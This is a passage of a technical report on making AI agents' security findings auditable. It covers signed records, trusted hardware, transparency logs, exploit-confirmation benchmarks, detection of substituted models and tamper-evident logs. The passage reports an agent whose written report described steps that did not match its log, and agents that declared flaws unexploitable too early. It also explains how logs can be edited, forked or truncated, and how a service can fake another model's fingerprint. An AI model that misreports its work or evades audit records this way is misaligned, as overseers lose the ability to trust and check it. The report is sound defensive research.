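The "running software" line includes the build and the time the process started, as well as the package version. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) discusses flaws fixed in the October 2026 release of PHP, a language that runs many websites. Installing the fixed package does not prove that an old process, with the flaw still in memory, has stopped. A flaw shown in one way of running PHP may also behave differently in another.

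Two other lines, the policy version and the link to the previous record, come from the minimal record proposed in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026). The policy version is included because the company may tighten its validation rules next month, and an auditor should still judge val-2 by version 7.

Most lines contain hashes because the prompts and server responses may be long or secret. The company has to keep the originals, since a hash can confirm that a file is the right one but cannot recreate a lost one. The weights line reads "hash not available" because a reader could mistake a blank for an oversight.

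### When the model runs on someone else's servers

If val-2 used an open-weight model on the company's own machines, the company could hash the weights and compare the result with the developer's signed list. With a closed model, the company sends a prompt to the provider and gets back text, usually with a model name. The company can request a dated release instead of a name such as "latest", which may refer to a different model next week, but it still has to trust that the provider named the model correctly.

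It is also hard to prove to anyone else what the provider said. The encrypted connection assures val-2 that the response came from the provider's server, but both ends of the connection hold the same key for the data, so the company could have written the response itself and an auditor could not tell. A signature from the provider over the prompt's hash, the response's hash, the model version and the time would fix this. The provider could then not deny having made the statement, although it could still have run a cheaper model and signed the name of the expensive one.

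Zhou's certificate has the same dependence, because it identifies a model only by provider, name and version. Anyone who doubts that the named model was used can test the model's behaviour or rerun recorded prompts, but both checks can give wrong results.

### What trusted hardware can add

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It can give the company evidence that does not rest on the provider's word alone:

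1. The chip maker puts a private key in each processor and certifies the matching public key.
2. The provider loads its model-serving program into protected memory, and the processor hashes the program.
3. That program hashes the model's weights as it loads them.
4. The company sends a nonce, a fresh random number.
5. The processor signs the program's hash and the random number, together with the weights' hash and a public key that the program has just created.
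6. The company checks the signature and compares both hashes with the values it expects. It then uses the new public key to make sure that it is talking to that program and no other.

The provider can publish the hash of its weights without revealing the weights. If an outside laboratory tested the model with that hash in September, the company could confirm that val-2 used the same model in November. The evidence record would then contain a hash signed by the processor instead of "hash not available".

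Someone still has to supply the expected values. If the provider keeps its serving program secret, the company can learn that the program has not changed but not what it does. The provider physically holds the machine, so the scheme assumes that the chip resists tampering by an owner with tools and time. It also depends on the chip maker protecting its keys.

The hardware also doesn't cover the rest of val-2's work. The protected program cannot detect whether val-2's prompt was altered before it arrived, or whether val-2 misreported the answer afterwards. Zhou similarly argues that even an agent running entirely inside trusted hardware may pick up new tools, and that an auditor cannot reconstruct its dealings with other agents unless someone keeps tamper-evident records of them.

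### Which mechanism supports which property

Brömme argues that asking whether evidence is "verifiable" is too vague. Each claim about a record should state the event, the property claimed, the mechanism behind it, the assumptions, the limits and the threat it addresses. Most of the mechanisms in Brömme's scheme have a counterpart in the pay-03 case:

| Mechanism | Property it supports | What must hold | What it leaves open |
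|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The stored finding matches the one originally hashed | The company kept the finding and uses the same format | Whether the finding is true or complete |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed the record | The key belongs to the named signer and nobody copied it | Whether the signer was honest |
| Outside timestamp | The record existed by 02:14:13 | Others can check the timestamping service | When the exploit itself ran |
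| Link to previous record | The records have a stated order | Gaps in the sequence are detectable | Whether anything else happened in parallel |
| Recorded grant | Somebody recorded the engineer's approval | Others can confirm the engineer's role and authority | Whether the approval was wise or lawful |
| Logger | The event passed through the logging system | Nobody can silently bypass the logger | Whether every relevant event did so |
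| Check for missing records | The expected records are present | The list of expected records does not come from val-2 | Events that nobody expected |
| Report by an auditing agent | The agent compared certain records with a policy | The policy is current and the agent read it correctly | Whether the company complied |

The last row is easy to overestimate, because an intruder or a planted instruction can mislead an auditing agent too. Brömme wants the agent's reports to have separate keys and a record of the model and prompt that produced them, and wants people to compare a sample with the original records. Brömme admits that checking the auditing agent may only move the problem up a level. The scheme is conceptual and untested, but an auditor can use it to interpret suppliers' claims. For example, "Our findings are cryptographically verified" probably refers only to the first two rows.

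The check for missing records measures coverage, which is the number of expected events with at least one valid record divided by the total number of expected events. Suppose all of val-2's test traffic has to pass through a gateway. The gateway logged 40 tests last night, and the findings database has records for 38 of them. Coverage is 38/40, or 95%, and somebody should look for the other two records. If the company had counted the expected tests from val-2's own records, it would have got 38/38 and not noticed that two were missing.

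### Why the agent needs other witnesses

In the pay-03 case, val-2 is the only source for the claim that a callback arrived. Someone who stole val-2's credential, or a bug in val-2's code, could produce the whole record even if no callback arrived.

Dykstra describes the same weakness in an agent that writes a patch, writes the tests, summarises the results and certifies that they are good enough. However tidy the paperwork, the agent is vouching for itself. Dykstra suggests three ways to separate the check from the work:

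- *Artifact diversity* means checking the result with something the agent neither wrote nor changed. For a patch, this could be an older set of tests. For pay-03, it could be a callback listener that another team maintains.
- *Process separation* means that the agent does not control the approval rules, the logging settings or the test that decides whether it succeeded. Val-2 should not be able to edit the isolation rule or switch off the gateway's log.
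- *Adversarial review* means that an independently run tool, model or person tries to prove the claim wrong. The fresh agent that disproved the OpenSSL flaw in Agarwal's project did roughly this.

The separation should grow with the consequences of the finding. A finding that stops card payments needs a second, independent record of the model and tools that produced it, while one that only moves a ticket up a queue hardly does.

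A separate listener would be easy to build. The company's test service creates a random value for each test and gives it to both val-2 and the listener. When pay-03 calls back with that value, the listener signs its own short record, and the isolation rule acts only if both records are present. To forge a finding, a thief would have to compromise the listener as well or make pay-03 send the value. The listener can't confirm "not exploitable" findings. For those, the company could run the same exploit against a copy of the server that is known to be vulnerable, and if the copy doesn't call back either, the test was broken.

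Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) extend this to whole chains of agents in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft for the IETF. The user's system records what the user asked for and approved, the agent records its actions and delegations, and the outside service records what it did. Each request carries a shared identifier so that an auditor can join the records later. In their example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The request passed through the traveller's agent, a booking agency's and an airline's, and without linked records the traveller can't tell which of them to ask for a refund.

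The draft keeps the store of audit records logically separate from the agent, because an agent's own records cannot settle a dispute with an outsider. It also permits a cheaper option, where each agent runs its own store and sends copies to the agents it deals with, but this requires more trust in the agent's operator.

### Transparency services

Separate witnesses inside one company still answer to the same management. If val-2 had warned about pay-03 a month before a real break-in, somebody senior might prefer that the warning had never existed. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF architecture that makes such a record hard to disown:

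1. The company signs val-2's evidence record, which makes it a *signed statement*.
2. It sends the statement to a *transparency service*, preferably run by someone else. The service checks the statement against its published rules, such as a list of accepted signers.
3. The service adds the statement to a log that only grows, and returns a *receipt*, which is its signed proof that the log contains the statement.
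4. The company stores the two together as a *transparent statement*. Anyone with the service's public key can check it without contacting the service.

The log can arrange its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. A receipt needs only one neighbouring hash per level to prove that an entry is in the tree, or about 20 hashes for a million entries. An insurer could therefore check that val-2's warning is in the log without seeing any other entry. The company can also keep the warning itself private by registering a statement that contains only the record's hash, then showing the record later if there is a dispute.

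A receipt proves nothing about findings that the company never registered. Brömme lists this among the threats, since an organisation could register only the records that make it look good. One remedy is to register the start of each test before anyone knows the result, so that others can notice if the result is missing. A dishonest service could also show different versions of its log to different people, so users need to compare the latest root hashes they received.

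Kühlewind and Birkholz treat both receipts and hardware attestation as optional. An attestation can support a statement about the environment where a record originated, and a receipt makes it hard to deny that the record exists. A company that expects only internal reviews may not need either one.

### FedTrust-CVDv2, a design for vulnerability evidence

Once val-2 has confirmed the flaw on pay-03, the company may want to warn the software's maker and eventually the public. FedTrust-CVDv2, the framework in Syed and Khan's paper, covers this step. It mainly addresses the risk that an approval can stay in force after the evidence behind it is out of date. For example, a manager might approve a private report on Monday, and an agent might use that approval on Thursday to send a revised version to a wider audience.

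The framework keeps the evidence in a *capsule*, which identifies the target and includes the criterion for success, the observations, the control tests and instructions for repeating the test. Each human approval is tied to the capsule's exact hash, one action, one audience and one text, and has an expiry date. A material change to any of these creates a new revision and cancels the approvals that depended on the old one.

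Before anything leaves the company, a program without any AI in it evaluates

Permit = *I* ∧ *E* ∧ *V* ∧ *H* ∧ *B* ∧ *F* ∧ *C*

where ∧ means "and", so a single failure blocks the action. The conditions are eligible identities (*I*), evidence that is fresh and within scope (*E*), enough independent verification for this action (*V*), human authority (*H*), an exact match of text, audience and evidence (*B*), no revocation or conflicting change of state (*F*), and any institutional requirements (*C*). One such requirement concerns the CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of software flaws. Only the organisations it has authorised may assign and publish entries, and the framework does not let an agent take their place.

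Independent verification means that another organisation repeats the test, and two agents in one company do not count. Verifier *j* reports

*D*ⱼ = *V*ⱼ ∧ ¬*N*ⱼ ∧ ¬*F*ⱼ

where ¬ means "not". The exploit must work on the vulnerable version (*V*ⱼ), must not appear to work on a comparable harmless system (*N*ⱼ), and must not work on the repaired version (*F*ⱼ). The harmless system is a good safeguard against the faulty callback listener that counted visits from a monitoring program. That listener would have reported success there too, and *D*ⱼ would have been false. If no repair exists yet, the company can still warn the maker privately, but going public may require stronger evidence.

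Syed and Khan tested the program on 675 invented cases. It accepted all 25 valid ones and rejected all 650 invalid ones. They then removed one safeguard at a time:

| Safeguard removed | Invalid cases accepted, out of 650 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Control tests | 75 |
| Verifiers from different organisations | 50 |
| Revocation check | 50 |
| Match with the exact evidence | 25 |
| Match with the approved audience | 25 |
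| Match with the approved text | 25 |

The 675 cases are just 27 scenarios, each repeated 25 times with only the identities changed. So removing the control tests let through three kinds of invalid request, and removing the check against the approved text let through one. Because Syed and Khan wrote both the rules and the cases, the test shows that the program applies its rules and that each of the six safeguards blocks something the others miss. It does not show how often such failures happen in practice or whether the rules are right.

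The PHP release shows why urgency and authority should be treated separately. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reported attempts to exploit the PHP flaws before their public disclosure, but was unsure whether any had succeeded on real systems. Under the framework, such a report would justify a quick, limited warning, approved by a person on call, but not automatic publication of the full details. Syed and Khan applied the framework to the case afterwards, and PHP's maintainers never used it. People also need time to approve actions, so the framework is better suited to disclosure over days or weeks than to a rule that isolates a server within a minute.

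### The IETF session on agent audit records

Every design so far has its own record format. If val-2's company, the software maker and a cloud provider each use a different one, an auditor will spend much of the investigation translating between them. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF session on forming a working group to solve this problem. Kühlewind argued that existing protocols could supply most of the parts, such as delegation tokens, workload names and transparency services, but that the records would need a new data model. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

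The IETF's November meeting in San Francisco included a "birds of a feather" session, where people discuss whether a problem deserves a working group. The agenda ruled out presentations of proposed solutions and gave 30 of the 90 minutes to open discussion of the scope and draft charter. Under the draft charter, the group would write an architecture, data models for the records and extensions to existing protocols, but would leave auditing policies and compliance rules to others.

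The agenda included "Logging vs Auditing", a distinction used throughout Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft. A log records separate events, such as "payment executed". An audit has to connect an event to what the user wanted, who delegated the task, and what the agent was allowed to do at that moment. These permissions can change during a single job, as agents ask for more or pass work to others. By this definition, the network log of pay-03's isolation is not an audit. Kühlewind and Birkholz intend the records for use after the event and leave real-time enforcement out of scope.

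Linked records also add to the privacy problem that Flanagan raised about fixed identifiers, and the agenda paired privacy with scope.

The agenda ended with questions to the room and next steps, but it is a plan written before the meeting and does not show whether participants backed a working group. Its three use cases were an ordinary user's agent, providing cloud services in a large company, and auditing audio and text. None concerned agents that supply security evidence. Until the IETF approves a charter, the proposed formats remain the work of individuals, and a company that wants prompt hashes, control tests or callback values in its records has to define those fields itself.

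## Experiments on whether agents' findings and stated models can be checked

An agent's finding, such as "the flaw on pay-03 is exploitable", and the name of the model that did the work are both hard to check from an evidence record alone, whatever format the company chooses. Several experiments published in 2026 tested such claims, some by giving agents flaws with known answers and others by secretly mixing one model's responses with another's.

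### Confirming a suspected flaw with an exploit

The main test of *AXE*, the system that starts from a suspected weakness and its location in the source code, used 40 critical flaws in real web applications. Each application ran in an isolated container. A separate program checked for an attack's effects, such as a changed database record, to decide whether the attack had worked. AXE exploited 10 of the flaws (25%) in a single run and 12 (30%) when it had five runs at each flaw. Without the source code and the details of the suspected weakness, it exploited 4.

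All 28 flaws that the agent failed to confirm were real, so a "not confirmed" result may be weak evidence that a flaw is absent. The researchers traced the causes of 25 of these failures, some of which had more than one cause. In 15 the agent misunderstood the flaw, in 11 it attacked the wrong part of the application, and in 11 it had not met some precondition, such as logging in with the right role. Twice it declared a flaw unexploitable before it had finished exploring.

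Suppose half of 100 suspected flaws are real, and an agent confirms 30% of the real ones and none of the others. It confirms 15 and leaves 85 unconfirmed, of which 35 are real. A failed confirmation therefore lowers the chance that a suspected flaw is real only from 50% to 41%. If the agent could confirm 95% of real flaws, a failure would lower the chance to about 5%. So a company needs to know its agent's miss rate before it closes a ticket because an exploit failed. AXE leaves unconfirmed reports for a person to review. All its runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current agents would probably miss fewer flaws.

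The benchmark contained no false reports, so it could not measure how often AXE confirms a flaw that isn't there. A smaller case study gives some evidence on this. A scanner produced 122 findings in Letta, a platform for AI agents, and AXE received the 9 that involved running code dynamically. It exploited 4 of them, but these led to only two distinct flaws. Three led to the same known flaw, although two of those three had pointed to other files. The fourth led to a flaw that had no public advisory and was already gone from the latest version of Letta. People examined the other 5 findings and found no way for an outsider to reach them. AXE averaged about eight minutes and 1.38 million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) per finding.

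AXE exploited 12 flaws in the main test, and for 11 of them its written report was good enough for someone to repeat the attack in a fresh environment. For the other, AXE's log contained the right commands, but its report described different steps that did not work. This mismatch is a good reason for an evidence record to keep the raw observations next to the claim.

*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) uses an AI judge instead of a fixed success test. FORGE reads the public description of a flaw, builds a small application around the vulnerable software package and attacks it. The judge runs on a different model from the attacker and examines each tool's output and the state of the server, ignoring the attacker's own assessment of the attack. FORGE at least triggered the flaw in 409 of 603 cases (67.8%), at an average cost of $1.50 per case.

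An audit of 91 of the judge's verdicts found 84 valid, 6 borderline and 1 that probably overstated the damage. The audit checked whether the logs contained the expected kind of evidence, but did not repeat the attacks. Even an error rate of a few per cent would matter if each verdict could lead to a server being isolated.

Shaikh also compared FORGE with CVE-GENIE, an earlier system that rebuilds the original software project instead of a small substitute. FORGE succeeded on 182 of the 287 flaws that CVE-GENIE had failed to reproduce, but failed on 89 of the 316 that CVE-GENIE had reproduced. The set of unconfirmed flaws therefore depends heavily on the method, so a record of a failed confirmation should include the agent's method.

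### When the target returns misleading evidence

The servers in those tests gave accurate responses, but an attacker who controls web-12 could make it give misleading ones. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to a validation agent's findings when the target's responses hide a flaw.

A proxy sat between the agent and Juice Shop, a practice web shop with deliberate flaws. The proxy passed on every request unchanged, and the shop carried it out. In one run of each pair, the agent received the shop's true responses, and in the other, the proxy altered certain responses according to a fixed rule. Both runs used the same flaw, prompt, tools and limits, and each began with a fresh copy of the shop.

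The experiment covered three flaws and five models: GPT-5.5, Qwen3.7-Max, Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each combination of flaw and model had 15 pairs of runs, for a total of 225 pairs, or 450 runs. Every model worked inside the same agent software, Claude Code, and could make at most 40 tool calls in 40 minutes per run, or 70 calls in 50 minutes for the flaw in the shopping basket.

| Flaw | What the proxy changed | How the agent could still find the flaw | Confirmed with true responses | Confirmed with altered responses |
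|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection, in which an outsider slips commands to the database | Every success of the usual kind looked like a failed login or an empty search | Write the attack in a different form | 44.0% | 0% |
| Access to another customer's basket | The first two views of it looked like the agent's own empty basket | View it a third time | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| A password hash inside a login token | The first token arrived without the hash | Log in again | 84.0% | 58.7% |

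A run counted as confirmed only if it met three conditions, which Chen and colleagues write as

*G* = *E* ∧ *C* ∧ *S*

*E* means that the agent obtained the necessary evidence, *C* that its final report stated the flaw, and *S* that the log of the run supported the statement. A lucky guess fails on *E*, and a discovery that the agent left out of its report fails on *C*. A program determined *E* from the logs. Two AI judges, who did not know the model or condition, separately determined *C* and *S*. They agreed on 416 of the 450 reports. A third party settled the other 34, and a human security expert then checked all 450.

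The altered responses stopped all five models from confirming the SQL injection. The typical misled run contained 14 more actions than its paired run with true responses, and 9 of them were repeats. In 19 of the 75 misled runs, the agent tried a different kind of attack, another entry point or an independent check, but none of these proved the injection. Chen and colleagues also gave a separate set of 18 pairs twice as much time. With true responses, 15 of the 18 agents reported the injection in the shop's search function, and with altered responses none clearly did. A long log of failed attempts is therefore poor evidence that a flaw is absent.

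With the login token, 44 of the 45 runs in which agents recovered the evidence ended in a well-supported report. Most of the losses came from agents that never obtained a second token. GPT-5.5 had the largest fall, at 53 percentage points. The overall fall for the shopping basket was only four runs out of 75, and one model did better with altered responses, by two runs out of 15, so chance could explain much of the shopping basket result.

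A stricter comparison includes only pairs in which the agent confirmed the flaw with true responses and received an altered response in the other run. Among pairs with a clear outcome, agents still confirmed the basket flaw in 13 of 21 and the token flaw in 38 of 48, but the SQL injection in none of 22.

The proxy disguised the SQL injection every time but stopped interfering with the basket after two views and with the token after one, so the experiment does not show that SQL injection is easier to hide than the other flaws. The difference may reflect how persistent the deception was. The alterations only concealed real flaws, so the results do not measure how easily a server could make an agent report a flaw that doesn't exist. All the runs used one practice shop, and larger budgets might give different results.

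Val-2's findings are most at risk when they clear a server that an attacker may already control. Running the same exploit against a copy known to be vulnerable would catch a broken test, but not an attacker faking the server's responses. The exploit would work on the copy and appear to fail on web-12, making the false "not exploitable" look better supported than before. The company would need evidence that an attacker controlling web-12 could not alter, such as an examination of the server's disk on another machine.

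### What laboratory targets leave out

FORGE builds small applications without logins, rate limits, firewalls or separate layers of servers, and designs them so that a successful attack leaves visible traces. Of the applications it managed to build and start, 96.5% were exploitable to some degree. A successful attack shows that an attacker could exploit the package under favourable conditions, which may not exist on pay-03. A failed attack is just as hard to apply to pay-03, because the small application may never have run the vulnerable code.

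AXE had a different advantage, because in its main test people gave the agent the location of each flaw, which they had worked out from patches, advisories and public exploits. Scanners in ordinary use often report the wrong location. The Letta study used a scanner's own locations, but covered only nine findings.

Laboratory tests also face less interference than tests on company networks. Nobody patches the server halfway through, and no monitoring program visits the callback address by accident. More importantly, the experimenters know which flaws are real. A company can't calculate val-2's miss rate from everyday work alone, because it doesn't know which of val-2's "not exploitable" findings are wrong. It has to plant known flaws among val-2's targets from time to time and count how many val-2 finds.

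### Advisories that can be replayed

If nobody knows the right answer, a company can at least check whether an assessment gives the same answer twice. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, built a system that writes signed advisories stating whether a known flaw affects a particular AI application. The system calls the application "Affected" only if three conditions hold:

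1. The vulnerable component is present.
2. The application used that component while the system was watching.
3. The security settings would allow an attack.

For example, if an application contains a vulnerable library for web requests, but the attack needs an outgoing connection and the application's network settings block them all, the advisory's status is "Not Affected". The system signs each advisory, enters it in a transparency log, and links it to a sealed list of the software, model, prompts, tools and security settings. To check an advisory, someone recreates everything on the list, runs the application again and compares the hashes of the two results. Radanliev and colleagues did this 100 times, and the hashes matched every time. Monitoring the application while it ran added about 8% to the processing time.

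The match was possible because the system excludes whatever the language model writes. It applies fixed rules to the record of network connections, tool calls and privileges, and uses a template for the explanation. The 100 matches therefore show that the rules and the recorded conditions are repeatable, not that an AI agent would reason its way to the same conclusion 100 times.

Radanliev and colleagues report a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.92, meaning that 96% of the system's "Affected" labels matched the answer key and the system found 92% of the cases the key marked as affected. But the answer key came from the system's own rules, because no independent answers existed for such applications, so these scores do not show that the labels are right. If a rule misunderstands a flaw, the advisory and the answer key will contain the same mistake. They acknowledge this, and present the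 results as evidence of internal consistency rather than accuracy in real use.

With some of the observations deleted, the rules tended to return "Not Affected". The paper calls this conservative, but for a defender it is the more dangerous mistake because the flaw remains unpatched. If the monitoring software always missed one kind of outgoing connection, the system would sign a false "Not Affected", and every replay with the same software would confirm it.

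### A valid signature on a wrong finding

The effect of a signature can be calculated in the same way as the effect of a second confirmation. By Bayes' rule, a valid signature multiplies the odds that a finding is true by

P(valid signature | true finding) / P(valid signature | false finding)

The service that runs val-2 signs every finding, so right and wrong findings both have a probability close to 1 of being signed, and a signature does not change the odds that a finding is right. If val-2's findings of a certain kind are right 70% of the time, a signed one has a 70% chance of being right. The signature does rule out forgery by anyone without the key, which raises confidence in the finding only as far as val-2's record justifies.

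Each of the 75 misled runs on the SQL injection could have produced a flawless evidence record, with the right model, the right prompt and an accurate copy of every response the agent received, yet none would have confirmed the flaw, which was there throughout. Once somebody discovered the deception, though, the company could use the records to find and retest every finding that relied on responses from that server.

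### Why replay does not replace provenance

The OpenSSL episode showed that people don't need to know who wrote a proof if anyone can rerun it. Eleven of AXE's reports met that standard, so replay might seem to make provenance unnecessary.

However, Radanliev and colleagues could repeat their assessments only because they had recorded the exact software, model, prompts and settings. Without that record, a different result might mean either that the first finding was wrong or that the setup had changed.

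Many findings also concern live systems that change. An engineer may have patched pay-03 by nine in the morning, and a failed exploit after that wouldn't show whether it would have worked at 02:14. The same request can also get different responses, as in ATOBench, where the proxy altered the first two views of the basket and let the third through unchanged. The company can examine the recorded responses, but it can't return the server to its earlier state.

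Some tests are too risky to repeat. One of AXE's successful exploits created a new administrator account. That did no harm in a container, but on a live payment server each replay would add another account that an intruder might use. A test that crashed the server once could also crash it again. The company running the server might reasonably accept one test during a quiet hour but refuse to repeat it for an auditor.

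Finally, an agent may act differently when given the same task again. In ATOBench, with true responses and a fresh copy of the shop for each run, the most successful model confirmed the SQL injection in 9 of 15 runs and the least successful in 4. Repeating a successful run with the same model would therefore often have failed, even though the first finding was correct. Shaikh notes that commercial models vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimize randomness in their output. An auditor should therefore replay the commands from the successful run, where that is safe, rather than ask the agent to solve the problem again.

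### Detecting a substituted model

A provider could save money by sending some of val-2's prompts to a cheaper model while still reporting the expensive one's name. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test for this that uses only the text of the responses. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights but no help from the provider.

The auditor runs the claimed model on each prompt and response to see how likely it would have been to choose each successive token. An unlikely token has a high *surprisal*, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. For a response of *L* tokens, the score is

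*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

where *s*ₜ is the surprisal of token *t*, *H*ₜ is the average surprisal the model expects at that point, *σ*ₜ² is its variance, and the sums run from 1 to *L*. If the claimed model wrote the response, *z* should usually be close to 0. A score above 3 means that the response would be very unusual for that model.

Honest providers use different settings, such as temperature, which also affect the scores. Settings tend to shift the scores of all the responses together, whereas a substitute model produces a few responses that stand out. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero. It then counts the responses that still score above 3, and raises an alarm if there are more than the claimed model produces under a range of honest settings. In a batch of 200 responses, the limit was between 5 and 8.

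Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 ordinary services offering one of two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and for 23 of the services it was below 1%. They then replaced about 10% of the responses with another model's. With Qwen3.8-27B as the claimed model, batches of 200 gave these detection rates:

| Model behind 10% of the responses | Detected with short responses | Detected with long responses |
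|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The test costs less than 16 US cents in provider charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. It did much better than two earlier tests, which detected none of the 10% substitutions when they had to allow for the same range of honest settings. It is weakest at detecting a switch to the previous release of the same model, which a customer might also easily overlook.

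An honest provider that openly adds its own instructions to each prompt also set off the alarm, in 79% of batches with short responses and 99% with long ones. An alarm therefore doesn't prove fraud, but it is a reason to ask the provider questions.

The test assesses a service over many requests and cannot identify which model produced a particular finding. If a provider diverts 10% of requests at random to a substitute model and val-2 makes 12 requests while investigating pay-03, the chance that the substitute answered at least one is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. An auditor could learn that the service is unreliable without learning whether the substitute affected the pay-03 finding.

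The company also can't run this test on a closed model, because it doesn't have the weights. *KBF* (2026) offers an alternative for customers who buy access through a reseller. The auditor asks the developer's official service a set of questions and keeps those with stable answers, preferring ones that a cheaper model answers differently. It then asks the reseller the questions it kept. Across 16 services from eight model families, the test detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 honest controls. Sixteen clean results are still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, by the same calculation as for val-2's admission tests. The test also uses the official service as its standard, so it would not detect a developer that had been using a cheaper model there from the start.

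Identifying the substitute model can be harder than detecting that a substitution happened. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proves that if two substitutes have the same average result on a test, an auditor can estimate only their combined share of requests. The auditor can't distinguish a service that sends 5% of requests to one and 15% to the other from a service that does the reverse. Providers may also try to deceive auditors, and Mei and colleagues cite work showing that a service can fake another model's behavioural "fingerprint".

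### Verifiable inference and AgentDID's watermark check

Auditors can check more if the provider cooperates. In *verifiable inference*, the provider supplies evidence that lets others check the calculation behind a response. Ordinary hashes are too strict for this, because the same model can produce slightly different numbers on different processors. Mei and colleagues point to SVIP, TOPLOC and DiFR as methods that tolerate such differences. TOPLOC uses locality-sensitive hashing, in which similar inputs tend to give similar outputs. Unlike a test on a batch of responses, this evidence could go into the record of a single finding. But the company would have to persuade the provider to supply it, and a provider that is cheating has little reason to agree.

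AgentDID, the blockchain-based design by Xu and colleagues, relies on a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a model leaves in its text. The model's operator publishes a way to detect the pattern but keeps the method of adding it secret. Before issuing a credential, the testing body sends the agent a new prompt and looks for the claimed model's watermark in the reply.

Xu and colleagues did not test how accurately this check recognises a model. Their security proof assumes that the watermark is secure, and their experiments measured other parts of the system. Registering an agent took about 15 seconds and cost $0.88. The later checks between two agents took about 13.5 seconds, and that time hardly changed when 50 pairs of agents ran them at once.

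Even a perfect watermark detector would miss the later switch of models that Ramil and colleagues warn about, because the testing body checks the model only when it issues the credential. An agent could also use a cheaper model from the start and forward only the test prompt to the model it claims to use.

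## Experiments on tamper-evident logs and reconstruction

When the payments manager asks at nine in the morning what happened to pay-03, the auditor has only the records that survived the night. Someone may have altered them, and some events may never have been logged. Researchers have tampered with logs to see which changes can be detected. They have also tested how much an auditor can recover when part of the record is missing.

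### How a chained and signed log exposes a change

When a log is both hash-chained and signed, the software that keeps it (the logger) computes a chained hash for entry *e*ₙ and a signature over that hash:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ) and *s*ₙ = Sign(*k*, *h*ₙ)

Here *h*₀ is a fixed starting value and *k* is the logger's private key. Suppose an administrator changes the second of three entries from "callback arrived" to "no callback arrived". The auditor recomputes the chain from the start (the hashes here are invented and shortened):

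| Entry | Text now in the log | Stored hash | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10, val-2 starts testing pay-03 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 02:14, no callback arrived | 8c07 | 51be |
| 3 | 02:15, the rule isolates pay-03 | d952 | 07c4 |

The first mismatch is at entry 2, so the auditor knows where the change begins. The administrator could replace the stored hashes with 51be and 07c4 to make the chain consistent again. But the old signatures would not match the new hashes, and nobody can make new signatures without *k*.

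Deleting entry 3 is much easier. The two remaining entries are unchanged, so their hashes are still correct and their signatures still valid. The auditor can detect the deletion only by comparing the log with a copy of the latest hash, or a count of the entries, stored elsewhere.

### What the tampering tests found

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests of five kinds of tampering with a ten-entry log: changing a field, removing an entry, swapping two entries, replacing a hash with random characters, and forging the first entry while adjusting the second to match. The checking software detected all 500 attempts, 100 of each kind. This is unsurprising because any change to the hashed text changes the hash. Repeating the same attack 100 times also adds little evidence. The removal tests deleted only an entry from the middle of the log, so they don't show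 whether the software would detect a deletion from the end. The log also uses a keyed hash instead of a signature, so anyone who can check the log has the secret key needed to forge it.

In a more revealing test, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026) built up their log one layer at a time and attacked each version at ten positions in a run of 10,000 simulated events, including the last two events. One attack was a fork, in which the attacker keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people.

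| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% means that the chain detected changes at nine of the ten positions. It missed only the last event, because no later event exists to reveal a change, so it should catch an edit to any of the other 9,999. But an intruder who has just acted has the most reason to remove the latest entry. The third version seals a tree of hashes after every 100 events, which also protects the last event once its batch is complete.

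Neither layer detects a fork, because each version of the log is internally consistent. The full system publishes one short hash per batch on a public blockchain, and a forked batch doesn't match the published hash. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the publishing fees at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network that runs on top of Ethereum. At one event a second, an intruder could rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds of the log without contradicting a published hash, provided nobody delays publication.

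Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that keeping such a hash with a timestamping service or in a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than using a blockchain, if the parties have agreed on the service or log beforehand. They did not test either alternative. Val-2's company already gets an outside timestamp for each evidence record, so it could have the same service timestamp the latest hash of its log.

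*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar log for agents' permissions that eases the conflict between detailed audit records and privacy law. The log chains together hashes of the content, so a company can erase old content and still verify the chain. An auditor could then confirm that a decision took place and what its outcome was, but could no longer read what the agent had seen.

### Missing events and false entries

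All these tests began with a complete and truthful log. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that hashes and signatures cannot show that a log was complete in the first place. Suppose the company claims that val-2 ran tests only between one and five last night, as its grant requires, and every test in val-2's log falls within those hours. There are two possibilities:

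1. Val-2 ran only those tests, and the claim is true.
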